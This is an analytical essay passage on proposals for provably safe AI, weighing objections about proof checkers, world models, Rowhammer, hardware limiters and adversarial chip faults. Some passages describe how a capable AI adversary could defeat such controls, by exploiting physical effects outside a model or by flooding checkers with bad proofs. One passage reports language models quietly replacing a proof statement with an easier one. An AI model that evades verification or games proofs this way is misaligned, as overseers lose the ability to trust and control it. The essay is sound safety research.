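Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. The claim relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a capable AI may find a way to do so.

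The inference works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but a proof may exist and still be too long to find. One gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studied a gatekeeper that reads an AI's programs and decides which may run. If the rules apply only up to a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any program. But a gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, about as long as it would take to run them.

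If programs can run without a time limit, no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests each even number in turn and does something forbidden only if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. A gatekeeper that monitors the program would detect a violation but could never establish that none will occur.

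Omohundro has answered objections of this kind by pointing out that engineers can design programs that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. Pérez-Acle's results are compatible with this answer. The gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and society would lose very little if it refused the Goldbach program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause trouble, not from typical ones.

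### Proofs without guarantees

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, warned against expecting too much of proofs. Its paper *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* takes its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen text. The proof was valid, but its description of the attacker was incomplete. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out.

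Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of security, and two years later another team broke the scheme because the proof contained an error.

MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a specification covers everything that matters or that a proof has no mistakes. It still strongly favoured proofs for advanced AI, arguing that a proved system "might work" and an unproved one definitely wouldn't. The cryptographic examples support MIRI's caution about proofs better than its prediction that unproved systems would fail.

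Tegmark and Omohundro propose to address the problem of specifications by starting with requirements that are easy to state. For instance, engineers can specify that nobody may log in without valid credentials long before anyone can specify "don't harm humans". Proof checkers are a good way to catch mistakes like the one in the signature scheme, but checkers have bugs too, and people are using AI models to find them.

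On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a checker bug that a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Six days later, they released another for the bug that the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had exploited. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw that its engineers had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in Lean's text-handling code, outside the core proof checker, but it made a nonsensical proof appear valid.

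### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a verification tool on the landing software. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but it could not show that the rover would land safely or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson cited an analysis in which software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

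He mainly criticised the suggestion that DNA synthesisers should require proof that their products are safe for people. He argued that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to simulate everything. His example was an oscillating system, such as a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k and is stretched by x, the total energy

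E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting position, however long it swings.

He also argued that physicists already know the relevant laws, because the standard model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. He said these theories hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than ten. He added that his immediate aims were more modest than judging DNA and included software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets.

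The modest aims are the more convincing part of this reply. A synthesiser that refuses a list of known pathogens is much easier to specify than one that makes only harmless DNA, although the 2023 paper called for the harder guarantee. Knowing the laws of particle physics helps less, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole memory chip from them. Engineers use simpler models, which can be wrong. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits without breaking any law of physics. Even the 20-centimetre limit holds only while the spring behaves as the formula assumes.

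Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Omohundro proposed keeping trustworthy records of every component from the factory onwards. Such records would make parts harder to swap but would not reveal the silent defects that factory tests miss.

### Moving the problem into the world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader framework with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

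Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular program-testing tool Hypothesis, criticised this framework in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that it only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people worked out directly how a system might cause harm. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle, and he warned about the same rounding problem that Jia and Rinard had demonstrated.

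The objection about weights is weaker against Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to replace networks with ordinary code. But their plan depends on turning what a network has learned into code, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as code. He reports that AI wrote verified code in 82% of tests in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These are good results for tasks already specified, but they don't show that AI can turn a pedestrian detector into a program with a proof.

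The objection about the world model is less serious when the model describes something engineers can test thoroughly. They can test a model of a chip against real chips, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with a RISC-V board. Nobody could test a model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's messages nearly as thoroughly. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one method among several.

### Real transistors and physical limits

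*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. A page in the book's online supplement, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, answers "No". It says a proof that such an AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. Its example is Rowhammer, which lets a program change a memory cell even when a proof based on the circuit diagram rules this out. Fetzer made a similar argument about physical machines, but without an attacker.

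Omohundro had reached a different conclusion about Rowhammer in 2024. He suggested that researchers include the memory chip's electromagnetic behaviour in the model, identify dangerous access patterns, and translate programs into versions that provably avoid them. This might well stop Rowhammer, but researchers can model only effects they already know about.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that people also need limits that don't depend on software or on a complete definition of harm. Young treats harm as a random quantity O, whose uncertainty H(O) measures how much information it takes to say whether each case is harmful. If I(O; S) is the information that a written specification S provides about this, then

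I(O; S) < H(O).

Suppose half of all cases are harmful, so that H(O) is one bit. A rule that is right 90% of the time, with equal error rates for harmful and harmless cases, provides only 0.53 bits about whether a case is harmful. But standard information theory allows the two sides of Young's inequality to be equal. The strict version assumes that no written rule can fully capture a concept like harm, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

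Young therefore proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force or reach. A circuit breaker works this way, tripping at a certain current whatever the software is doing. The interlocks on the Therac-20 also worked this way and protected patients from faulty software. A simple limiter gives an attacker far fewer targets than a chip that has to run a proof checker. But such limits don't stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine, or an AI from causing harm through text. Young presents the idea as a backstop for robots and similar machines, and the work is still at an early stage.

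### Chance and attack

Accidental and deliberately caused chip failures are different problems, though the debate often treats them as the same. Engineers can estimate the risk from accidents. If the chip that checks proofs has 1,000 undetected errors per billion hours (1,000 FIT) and each check takes an hour, an error affects one check in a million. Most errors would make the checker crash or reject a good proof. If only one in 1,000 makes it accept a bad one, the chance of accepting a bad proof is one in a billion, and a second checker on different hardware would reduce it further. Random faults are therefore not a strong reason to reject Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

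A low failure rate on random inputs doesn't protect a machine from an adversary who can choose its inputs. Suppose a flaw in a chip causes dangerous behaviour for one input in a trillion. A computer that receives 30 random inputs a second would encounter the flaw at a rate of about 108 FIT, but an attacker who knows the dangerous input can send it immediately. Identical backup chips don't help, because the same input triggers the flaw in all of them.

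Attackers can exploit random faults by trying repeatedly. If each bad proof has a one-in-a-billion chance of being accepted, an attacker who submits a billion of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. At one hour per proof, one checker would take 114,000 years to process that many, but a million checkers working in parallel would take only six weeks. Limiting attempts and checking every accepted proof a second time would greatly reduce this risk.

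Tegmark and Omohundro cite von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from parts that fail at random, and want researchers to extend it to deliberate attacks. But von Neumann's formulas assume that parts fail independently with a known probability, and neither assumption need hold when an attacker causes the failures.

Instead of a failure rate, Omohundro proposes a proof that a system is secure against a specified class of adversaries, such as those who can send a chip any program but cannot open its case. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every attack that its model of the adversary allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. It does not cover attacks that use a physical effect missing from the model. Engineers can describe fairly well the attacks available to a human thief with ordinary tools, but nobody can do so for an AI more capable than any person, which is the adversary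 Tegmark and Omohundro most want to stop.

Omohundro has also compared his approach to bridge building, where engineers follow precise rules and bridges rarely collapse. One critic replied that the rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and sees this as a reason to demand proofs.

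### What cheaper proofs change

People had verified the seL4 kernel only with enormous effort, and the proposal depended in 2023 on Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make such work fast and routine. The verification of xv6 in 2026 supports this prediction, so the effort that proofs require is now a much weaker reason to reject the plan. This barely affects Dickson's objection, because he already expected AI to help with proofs and thought modelling and measuring the world was harder.

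When proofs take less work, engineers can more easily respond to a mistake in a model. If they found a new physical effect in a chip, they might be able to add it to the model and repair the proofs within days, much as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents adapted their proofs to a corrected processor model. But engineers would still have to experiment on real chips to discover the effect.

People also have to check that a proof is about the right statement. Derek Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a statement with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. A checker with a fixed specification would reject the substitution, but the danger remains if an AI also helps to write the specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro expect it to do.

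Their plan lets AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Lean's developers have already gone further by having Claude write the con-leche checker. That is reasonable for mathematics, where other people's checkers can confirm the result. But a checker used to control a possibly hostile AI needs much stronger independent evidence that it is correct if a similar AI wrote it.

AI also makes it easier to search for flaws, as the bugs in Lean show. A valid proof gives defenders a lasting advantage against programming mistakes, because it rules out every violation of the specification that could occur under the machine model. Defenders have no such advantage where a real chip differs from its model, because they have to find every difference that an attacker could use, while the attacker needs only one.
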